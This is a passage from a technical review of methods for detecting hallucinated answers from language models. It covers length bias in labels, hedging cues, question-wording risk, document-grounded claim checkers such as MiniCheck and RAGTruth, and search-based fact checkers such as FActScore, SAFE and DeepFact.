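On the 200 human-labeled answers, GPT-4o-mini's labels had an agreement score of 0.723 with the human consensus, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The large share of disputed answers widens that gap. The three people who rated each answer agreed well (a kappa of 0.799, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

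Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that labelling errors that are independent of a detector's scores add noise and can pull its AUROC towards 0.5, but don't systematically favour any method. If the errors and the scores both depend on something else, such as length, the AUROC is biased.

A small example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a test set has 100 true and 100 false answers, and half of each group are long. Length says nothing about truth here, so a detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling rule marks every long answer false. The 50 long true answers join the false group, which now has 100 long answers and 50 short ones, while the true group has only 50 short answers. In two thirds of the pairs, the answer labelled false is longer, and in the remaining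 third the two tie, so the length detector's AUROC rises to

$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.83$$

A perfect detector, which gives every false answer a score of 1 and every true answer a score of 0, also gets 0.83 with these labels, so the test can't distinguish it from one that has no information about which answers are false.

Many published detectors depend on length to some extent. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer and treats a low product as a warning sign. If the model gives every word a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.66 for a four-word answer but 0.28 for a twelve-word answer. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that length correlated strongly with Eigenscore, a detector that measures how much a model's activations vary across repeated answers (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), and less strongly with semantic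 entropy (0.44 and 0.63).

Switching to GPT-4o-mini's labels lowered the scores of many of these detectors, especially on Mistral's answers. The largest drop reported in the abstract was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, where the score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% fall from the starting value. The abstract gives it as 45.9% because it divides the fall by the lower score. Neither percentage accounts for the chance score of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters. Semantic entropy held up better. Its average for Mistral, without the sample answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.712, and for Llama it rose slightly.

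The researchers also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding any information. On the Google questions, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. It rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on trivia. The paper doesn't name the detector, but the starting values for the Google and trivia questions match those of perplexity with ROUGE-L labels. The AUROC probably rises because repetition increases *n* in the formula but not *L*, so more correct answers fall below 0.3 and the labels depend even more on length.

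Santilli and colleagues found length less useful for detecting false answers. They tested eight methods on four models and four question sets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. Length did well when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from grading models. The grading models' labels also matched human labels best on a set of 450 answers, each rated by four people. Both studies found that word-overlap labels exaggerate the value of length, but they differ on how useful length remains with better labels, possibly because they used different models and prompts.

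Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and forms part of the detector, its mistakes may appear in both and inflate the detector's score. One version of ROUGE-L avoids the length problem by measuring only how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. But under this version, a model can get credit for listing several guesses if one is correct.

### Hedging

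A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "might" that signals doubt. If models hedged mainly when they were wrong, a program could find many false answers by searching for such phrases.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how well this works when nobody asks the model to state its confidence. They put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version with a key detail removed. Two of the researchers marked the responses against an answer key and sorted them by wording. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedged and "definitely" as assertive, and put everything else, including plain statements, in a middle category.

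Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge does carry some information. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11.1% of their correct ones. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUROC follows directly from these two rates:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.247-0.111}{2}\approx 0.57$$

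The study's own figure, based on all three categories, is 0.56. The models attempted 1,169 answers, of which about 518 were wrong. Based on the published rates, a rule that flagged every hedged answer would flag about 200 answers, including about 128 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would be about 60%, compared with 56% for a majority baseline that treats every answer as correct.

The 75.3% share of wrong answers without a hedge depends partly on how the researchers defined hedging. They put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some mildly cautious answers count as unhedged. Hedging was also hard to label consistently. The raters' first attempt gave a kappa of only 0.498, and they reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again. The share also varied by model, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

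A program that searches for a fixed list of hedging words can also mistake a statement of risk for doubt. In "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding", the word "may" describes a real risk that affects some patients, not the writer's uncertainty about the statement.

Could the choice of words tell a reader more if the model were asked to express its doubts? Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 question sets. Their prompt told the models to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence when unsure. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled further responses to the same question and had another model check whether each one contradicted it. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. They then averaged the confidence over all the sentences *S<sub>E</sub>* that contained a given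 phrase *E*:

$$c(E)=\frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s\in S_E}\text{conf}(s)$$

This allows a model to use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it uses the word consistently. The models were fairly consistent within one question set. When Liu and Cohan used these averages to predict confidence on new questions from the same set, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, it was between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's error growing from 0.11 to 0.26. A table that converts "perhaps" to 60% confidence would therefore need checking for every new task.

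Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from one question set to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So the presence of a hedge may be informative for many models, but the choice between "possibly" and "perhaps" is usually not very informative.

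Language models also have difficulty choosing words for a known probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models received simulated predictions and picked one of seven phrases for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually picked the same phrase for the same input, but higher probabilities didn't reliably get phrases expressing greater likelihood. The models did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the relevant summary numbers directly didn't solve the problem.

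Even a model whose hedges perfectly matched its confidence, as Liu and Cohan measure it, would not hedge a false answer it gives every time.

### The wording of the question

Some questions are more likely than others to get a false answer. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for features that predict this in 369,837 questions from 13 existing collections. They used GPT-4o to label 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether the question is vague, contains a negation or uses a pronoun that refers to nothing in the question. Parsing software and a token counter supplied four numerical features, including the question's length. (The paper elsewhere puts the total at 22.)

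To measure risk, the researchers had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question. They scored each answer with a weighted sum of a grading model's yes-or-no verdict (weight 0.6) and two measures of text overlap (weights 0.3 and 0.1), and counted answers scoring above 0.5 as hallucinations. The grading model's verdict alone determines the result, because the overlap measures can add at most 0.4. A question was "safe" if none of its six answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

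They then estimated how each feature was related to risk with the others held constant. Vagueness had the strongest link to higher risk, with an odds ratio of 2.38. For a question that otherwise had a 25% chance of being risky, this would mean a 44% chance. The odds ratio was 1.76 for questions with several subordinate clauses and 1.36 for those with a negation. Rare words made little difference (1.10), and the presence of names made no measurable difference. Questions that GPT-4o had labelled answerable were much safer (0.33), but that label is partly a judgement about whether a clear answer exists, not just a feature of the wording.

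The share of risky questions also varied greatly with the format of the task. It was 8.0% for questions that came with a passage containing the answer, 23.1% for multiple-choice questions and 44.5% for open questions without a passage. Longer questions were safer across the whole collection, probably because questions with a passage attached are both longer and easier, but among open questions the risk rose with length. A rule learned from the whole collection would therefore wrongly rate longer questions as safer when someone types open questions into a chatbot.

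Vague questions may also differ from precise ones in difficulty or subject. Watson and colleagues adjusted for the other features and still found that vague questions were about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky, but they describe this as an association. They tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

Sadi and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they made questions vaguer while keeping the correct answers the same. For example, they replaced a question about which tribe Geronimo led with "Of which tribe was this chief?" The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% with the complete questions to 52.0% with the vague ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was correct only on the complete version in 97 and only on the vague version in 20.

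When the questions were vague, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, so the share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The share that ended in a correct answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

The difference depends on how a study counts a reply such as "Which chief do you mean?" Sadi and colleagues' raters at first marked many of these replies wrong, and the researchers reclassified 247 replies after noticing the problem. Watson and colleagues have no separate scoring category for such replies, so some of the risk they associate with vague questions may come from GPT-4o asking for clarification.

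When the models guessed at a missing detail, their answers rarely indicated it. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or the missing context before answering. Wrong answers to these questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Checking the question for missing details can therefore identify a risk that isn't apparent from the answer's wording.

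But a score based only on the question estimates the risk of a false answer without assessing the answer the model gives. "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" gets the same score whether the model replies "Nothing in particular happens" or "You may develop arthritis". The score therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for distinguishing true from false answers to the same question, even if it is useful for ranking different questions. However, it is available before the model writes anything, and Watson and colleagues suggest using it to decide when a system should first ask the user for clarification or look up sources.

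## Checking an answer against a supplied document

A detector can check an answer's claims if it has a document to compare them with. A summary always has one, the text being summarized. So does an answer that a chatbot writes from retrieved text, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with the passages that might support it.
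3. Use an entailment model or a general language model to score how well each passage supports the claim.
4. Accept the claim if its best score is above a threshold.
5. Accept the answer if all its claims pass.

If *M(D, c)* is the checker's score for passage *D* and claim *c*, the score for the whole answer is

$$\min_i \max_j M(D_j, c_i)$$

Each claim keeps its maximum score across the passages, so one supporting passage is enough. The answer then takes the minimum score among its claims, which means that a single unsupported claim is enough to flag it. In *MiniCheck*, a paper on a family of small checkers, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) take the maximum over documents and set the threshold at 0.5. Most of the checkers they tested gave scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold made little difference.

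Suppose a shop's written policy is "Customers may return unused items within 30 days for a full refund." Its chatbot tells a customer, "You can get a refund on unused items within 30 days, and return shipping is free." The table shows plausible scores for the two claims. The last column shows whether each claim is true if the written policy is out of date and the shop now allows 14 days but pays for return shipping.

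| Claim | Score | Verdict from the old policy | True under the new policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds are available within 30 days | 0.97 | Supported | No |
| Return shipping is free | 0.04 | Unsupported | Yes |

The detector flags the answer because the shipping claim brings its overall score down to 0.04. If the shop has changed its policy but not the document, the scores stay the same, so the detector accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Both verdicts are still correct about whether the claims match the old document. They should reverse if the detector is given the new policy as its source.

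The policy doesn't mention shipping, so it doesn't contradict the claim. Entailment models usually label missing support and contradiction separately, but Tang and colleagues combine them into "unsupported", partly because contradictions were rare in their test data. The combined label is enough to decide whether to block an answer, but separate labels help when repairing one. If the chatbot had promised 60 days, a developer could change the number to 30, but they could only delete the shipping claim or look for another source.

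### How finely to split the answer

One sentence can contain several claims. Tang and colleagues cite a summary sentence saying that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview it summarises, the expert accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it for labour. The interview therefore supports three of the sentence's four claims, but not the claim that experts disagree with the airlines about weather.

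Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting sentences into claims and checking each one separately. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Splitting raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered their best small checker's from 74.7% to 73.3%. It also multiplied the cost by two to four.

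Splitting an answer into claims can lower accuracy because each additional check is another chance to reject something the document supports. If a checker wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, it would flag 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%, of fully supported answers with 30 claims. Having that many claims isn't unusual, as Tang and colleagues cite a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41.

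Dividing a longer text into sentences seems more useful. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker they sell, which combines the verdicts of three language models. It correctly judged 15 summaries of news articles that one of those models got wrong when used alone. In eight of these, it found a single wrong detail by checking the summary one sentence at a time. AI agents did this error analysis and nobody checked it, so the count is only a rough guide.

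A sentence taken out of an answer may also become ambiguous. "It lasts 30 days" could refer to the refund period or the warranty. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences so that they made sense alone, which changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. The rewriting did not change GPT-4's accuracy as a checker, and the accuracy of their best small checker fell by 0.6 points. They suggest that checkers can often guess the missing context when the document covers the same subject. Rewriting probably matters more when a program must use the claim to search for relevant passages.

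### Small trained checkers and large models

A general language model can work as a checker with only a prompt. *ThinknCheck* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to use only the facts in the document, explain the reasoning briefly and answer "YES" or "NO". A small checker needs training examples, and having people find and label thousands of subtle errors is expensive.

Tang and colleagues had language models write many of the examples. GPT-4 started from a claim and wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when combined. For the claim that online orders qualify for a 30-day refund, one sentence might state that online orders are standard purchases and the other that standard purchases qualify for a 30-day refund. GPT-4 then wrote a document that supported the claim by including both sentences, and another that no longer supported it because one sentence was missing. The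 researchers also had GPT-4 summarise parts of human-written documents, and removed sentences from the documents to see which claims lost their support.

These methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, choosing examples that earlier models had got wrong. They trained several small models and tested them on LLM-AggreFact, which then had about 13,000 human-labelled test claims from ten datasets.

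| Checker | Average balanced accuracy | Cost of running the test |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, the best earlier small checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also found a small gap, with accuracies of 83.1% for MiniCheck and 84.3% for the newer GPT-4o.

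Errors in the test labels can make checkers seem closer in performance than they are. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and used language models to find labels that might be wrong. They examined 344 examples by hand and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. With the labels corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, a newer 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers. Its macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Giving o1 nine worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 88.7.

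The corrections may have favoured large models somewhat, because the researchers reviewed only labels that at least one of four large models had disputed. They left those four out of the ranking, but similar models remained in it. They warn against applying their error rate to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

A small checker may also need training for a new subject. On the financial claims in *FISCAL* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was 71.7% accurate, and training on similar claims raised this to 86.7%. The gains on two other financial datasets were smaller, from 69.2% to 75.6% and from 58.6% to 62.6%.

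Progress on LLM-AggreFact since 2024 has been modest. The benchmark now has an eleventh dataset, but Hobbs and Hinson publish a score for each dataset, so results on the original ten can still be compared. On those ten, their checker, GauntletScore, averages 78.7%. The best published single model, nimble-v4-max, averages 78.4%, about three points above GPT-4's result in 2024. On all eleven, both score 79.5%. GauntletScore combines three models, and on a sample of 2,992 claims one of them scored 79.6% alone, against 80.0% for the combination, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

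Faulty labels may explain part of this plateau. Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore's biggest advantage is on the same dataset, where the test has only 57 unsupported claims.

### How RAGTruth's labels work

LLM-AggreFact added the RAGTruth dataset, which contains errors that language models made while writing from documents. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising news articles. Each model gave one answer to each of the 2,965 inputs, for a total of 17,790 answers.

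Two people independently marked the wrong or unsupported words in each answer, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% on the marked spans. The annotators sorted the spans into four types, based on whether the text conflicted with the source or added to it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. In one example, the source recommended 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for 3D ultrasounds and 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The answer gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict.

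Unsupported additions were far more common than conflicts. Niu and colleagues counted an addition as a hallucination even if it might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant accepts credit cards. They marked these additions separately so that other researchers can exclude them, and did the same when a model had treated a blank field in the restaurant data as a "no".

Overall, 43.1% of the answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 68.6% for descriptions of businesses and about 30% for the other tasks. Across models, it ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B.

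The researchers set aside 2,700 answers for testing, and later detectors such as *LUMINA* (2025) use the same set. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to find hallucinations, caught 97.9% of the answers that contained one (its recall), but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged contained one (its precision). On the business descriptions, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, about what a detector would get by flagging everything. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the rest of RAGTruth, had a recall of 80.7% and a precision of 76.9%. Some of that advantage may come from learning these annotators' rules, since its training answers came from the same tasks and models as the test answers.

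Finding the exact words was harder. GPT-4-turbo's precision fell to 18.4%, and the trained model's to 55.6%.

Niu and colleagues also used the trained detector to choose between two models' answers to the same input. When they chose at random between answers by Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 52.4% contained a hallucination. When they accepted only answers in which the detector found no hallucination, 19.3% still contained one, and for 122 of the 450 inputs neither answer qualified. With answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same filter reduced the rate from 9.8% to 4.8%. An answer that passes the detector is therefore much less likely to contain a hallucination if it comes from a model that makes fewer errors.

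### Adding word overlap

Words shared between an answer and the document are easy to check for, but they can be a misleading sign of support. "Customers may not return unused items within 30 days for a full refund" has almost the same words as the shop's policy but contradicts it. An answer can also share few words with the policy and mean much the same, as in "You have a month to send things back."

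*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines word overlap with two existing entailment models. It divides the text into windows of 320 tokens, scores each window with both models, and records the highest and average scores. It also uses the lengths of the source and the answer, the ratio between them, ROUGE-L, and Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A simple classifier turns these features into a probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

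They tested it on HaluEval with cross-validation, so the classifier never scored an answer it had trained on. For each task, they picked the threshold with the highest F1 among those with precision of at least 0.70. They chose these thresholds using the same predictions they evaluated, so the reported results may be slightly optimistic.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 |
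| Question answering | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| Dialogue | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 |

HALT-RAG may have achieved its near-perfect result on the question-answering part of HaluEval without checking much of the content, because it uses length as a feature and length alone separates many of the factual answers from the hallucinated ones. Goswami and Kurra instead attribute the result to the answers being short and unambiguous.

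The researchers tested each feature's contribution only on summaries. F1 fell by 4.5 points without the entailment scores, by 2.1 without the contradiction scores, and by 1.3 without the overlap and length features. On that task, at least, most of the useful information came from comparing meanings.

HALT-RAG can also skip uncertain cases instead of classifying them. When it skipped the roughly 10% of summaries where its confidence was lowest, precision rose from 0.712 to 0.798. Someone would have to check the skipped summaries another way.

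### Scoring models with FACTS Grounding

Developers also use automatic checkers to compare how faithfully models follow a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a model writes a long answer from a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Google DeepMind (2024), which developed the benchmark, says it has 1,719 examples. Several language models judge the answers. They first reject any that don't do what the user asked, so a model can't score well by copying one sentence from the document. They then count a remaining answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it.

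Combining several judges should reduce the effect of any one model's bias. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists the original three judges as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the leaderboard opened in December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with 83.6%.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with the same prompts but newer judges, so a change in a model's score between versions may come from the judges. This version is now one of four benchmarks in a larger suite. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score for the whole suite as 68.8, which can't be compared with the earlier 83.6% because the suite also covers images, web search and answers from memory.

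More recent figures come from Vectara, a company that ranks models with its own hallucination checker. Hobbs and Hinson cite its October 2026 table, which gives hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models when they write from a document. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Newer models may add more material that isn't in the document, but the difference could also arise if the checker wrongly rejects certain styles of paraphrase.

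### Where document checks fail

Taking the highest score from any single passage fails when a claim depends on two passages. Suppose one page of the shop's policy sets the 30-day limit and another doubles it for December purchases. "You have 60 days to return a December purchase" follows only from the two pages together, so it scores low against each. If the score rises sharply when a developer joins the pages and checks again, separating them caused the low scores.

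Tang and colleagues didn't need to join documents on their benchmark because its claims rarely require evidence from several places, so good scores there are weak evidence that a checker can combine facts. Seo and colleagues tested this ability with HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 74.9 on HoVer and 59.3 on CoverBench, while o1 with worked examples scored 85.3 and 75.1. Training can close part of the gap. When the researchers added 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to another small checker's training data, its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

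Missing context can leave a claim with no clear verdict. Seo and colleagues removed about 42% of their initial examples because a language model judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own. One statement in the original data was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" meant. In another example, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. Disagreement between good checkers is a useful warning of ambiguity. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

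A wrong source is harder to notice because the scores can look normal. The false 30-day claim scored 0.97 against the outdated refund policy, and it could score just as high against the policy for another country's shop. Goswami and Kurra tested HALT-RAG only with clean, relevant documents and list irrelevant retrieved text as an untested problem. To catch these errors, someone has to check the document's origin and age or compare it with other sources, for example through a search.

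A checker may flag a true statement because the document does not mention it, as with free return shipping under the new policy. "Unsupported" is then the correct verdict. A checker may also be too strict and reject a claim that the document does support. Hobbs and Hinson's checker accepted only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources, while one of its models used alone accepted 88%. In a sample of errors, the checker had often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing. A rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source rejected 107 supported claims across the whole benchmark and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

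Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. In the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, 15,102 claims are supported and 1,269 are not. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of the unsupported claims and accepted 84.9% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. But it rejected about 2,280 supported claims and about 1,150 unsupported ones, so two out of three flags were wrong. When the more lenient of its two fast models was used alone, about 48% of that model's flags were correct, but it missed 21% of the unsupported claims, compared with 9% for GauntletScore.

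## Checking an answer against outside sources

When nobody supplies a document, a detector has to find its own evidence, usually by searching the web or a reference work such as Wikipedia. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie is an inspiration to every scientist. She was born in Warsaw and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. As a child, she was afraid of dogs." Most detectors of this kind work roughly as follows:

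1. Extract the claims from the answer.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie".
3. Set aside anything that nobody could prove true or false, such as the remark about inspiration.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Compare the claim with the search results, using an entailment model or a general language model.
6. Label the claim supported, contradicted or undetermined.

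Here the detector should find support for the claim about Warsaw. It should mark the claim about the prize as contradicted, because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. If no page mentions dogs, the last claim stays undetermined.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) has a language model do the first three steps at once. The model reads one sentence at a time, along with the question, up to three earlier sentences and the next one, so it can usually work out who a pronoun like "she" refers to. It extracts claims about a single event or state and ignores opinions, advice and fiction. This method found 2.31 checkable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 in GPT-4's short stories. VERISCORE then enters each claim into Google unchanged and gives a second model the titles and text snippets of up to ten results.

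### FActScore and the share of supported claims

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, credit FActScore as the first method to check long texts claim by claim. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia. For an answer *y* with a list of facts *A<sub>y</sub>* and a source *C*, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

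$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its answers, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. Splitting the text into individual facts mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

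The formula gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong birthplace counts the same as a wrong minor film credit. It also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, and it doesn't penalise an answer for containing very few facts.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. A program retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked a language model whether each fact was true. For each of the three systems, the best version of the program came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score. A close total doesn't show that the program can identify which facts are wrong, because facts wrongly accepted and facts wrongly rejected cancel out. Flipping a coin for every fact would give each system 50%, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score and 8.3 from ChatGPT's. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately but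 often gave less accurate totals, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts.

### SAFE and F1 at K

Researchers at Google DeepMind released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on any subject. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting text into facts, then rewrites vague references and drops facts it judges irrelevant. For each remaining fact, a language model sends a series of search queries and decides whether the results support it.

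SAFE's score also rewards answers for containing enough information. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and the score is zero if *S* is zero. Precision and recall describe the answer here, not a detector's flags as in earlier sections.

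Suppose an answer has 9 supported and 3 unsupported claims, and *K* is 20. Precision is 9/12 = 0.75, recall is 9/20 = 0.45, and F1 at K is 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 / 1.20 = 0.56. The table compares this answer with a very short one and a long, careless one.

| Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
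| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The answer with 20 unsupported claims gets the best score, and the one with none gets the worst. F1 at K can be useful for comparing models that write long, informative answers, but it is a poor way to judge whether a single answer is safe to rely on.

The score also depends on *K*, and the first answer's would rise from 0.56 to 0.86 if *K* were 9. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, so adding a model that writes long answers can raise *K* and lower the other models' scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) found that changing the group of models shifted F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall measure without a fixed count. It collects facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures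 how many the answer covers.

A model can also raise its score with claims that are true but off the subject. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of questions. Those figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the filtering model removed were actually irrelevant. But the problem is serious if a developer trains a model on such a score. Under one training method the researchers tested, the model's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

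### How accurate search-based checkers are

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, DeepMind's fact-checking system, SAFE, agreed with crowd workers on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, and it was about 20 times cheaper than the workers. The researchers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a critic of AI claims, objected that the comparison only showed SAFE to be better than underpaid crowd workers, a much lower standard than professional fact-checkers.

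Marcus's objection is a good one. If the sample was typical, SAFE was right and the crowd wrong on about 21% of all the facts, but the comparison also doesn't show how often both were wrong on the 72% where they agreed.

More qualified people can do badly too, at least on hard material. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 real sentences they had altered to make them false. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence gathered by AI checkers.

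Huang and colleagues then used 621 claims, including the hidden ones, to test several automatic checkers. VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE judge claims mainly from search snippets, and FIRE keeps searching until its confidence is high enough. GPT-Researcher is a general research program. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, summarises whole documents and then queries them again with detailed questions. All results below use GPT-4.1.

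| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

Based on the published counts, roughly 60% of the test claims were supported, so always answering "supported" would have done about as well as FIRE and better than SAFE or VeriScore. The older checkers did poorly because the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a long document. SAFE, for example, accepted only 41% of the supported claims.

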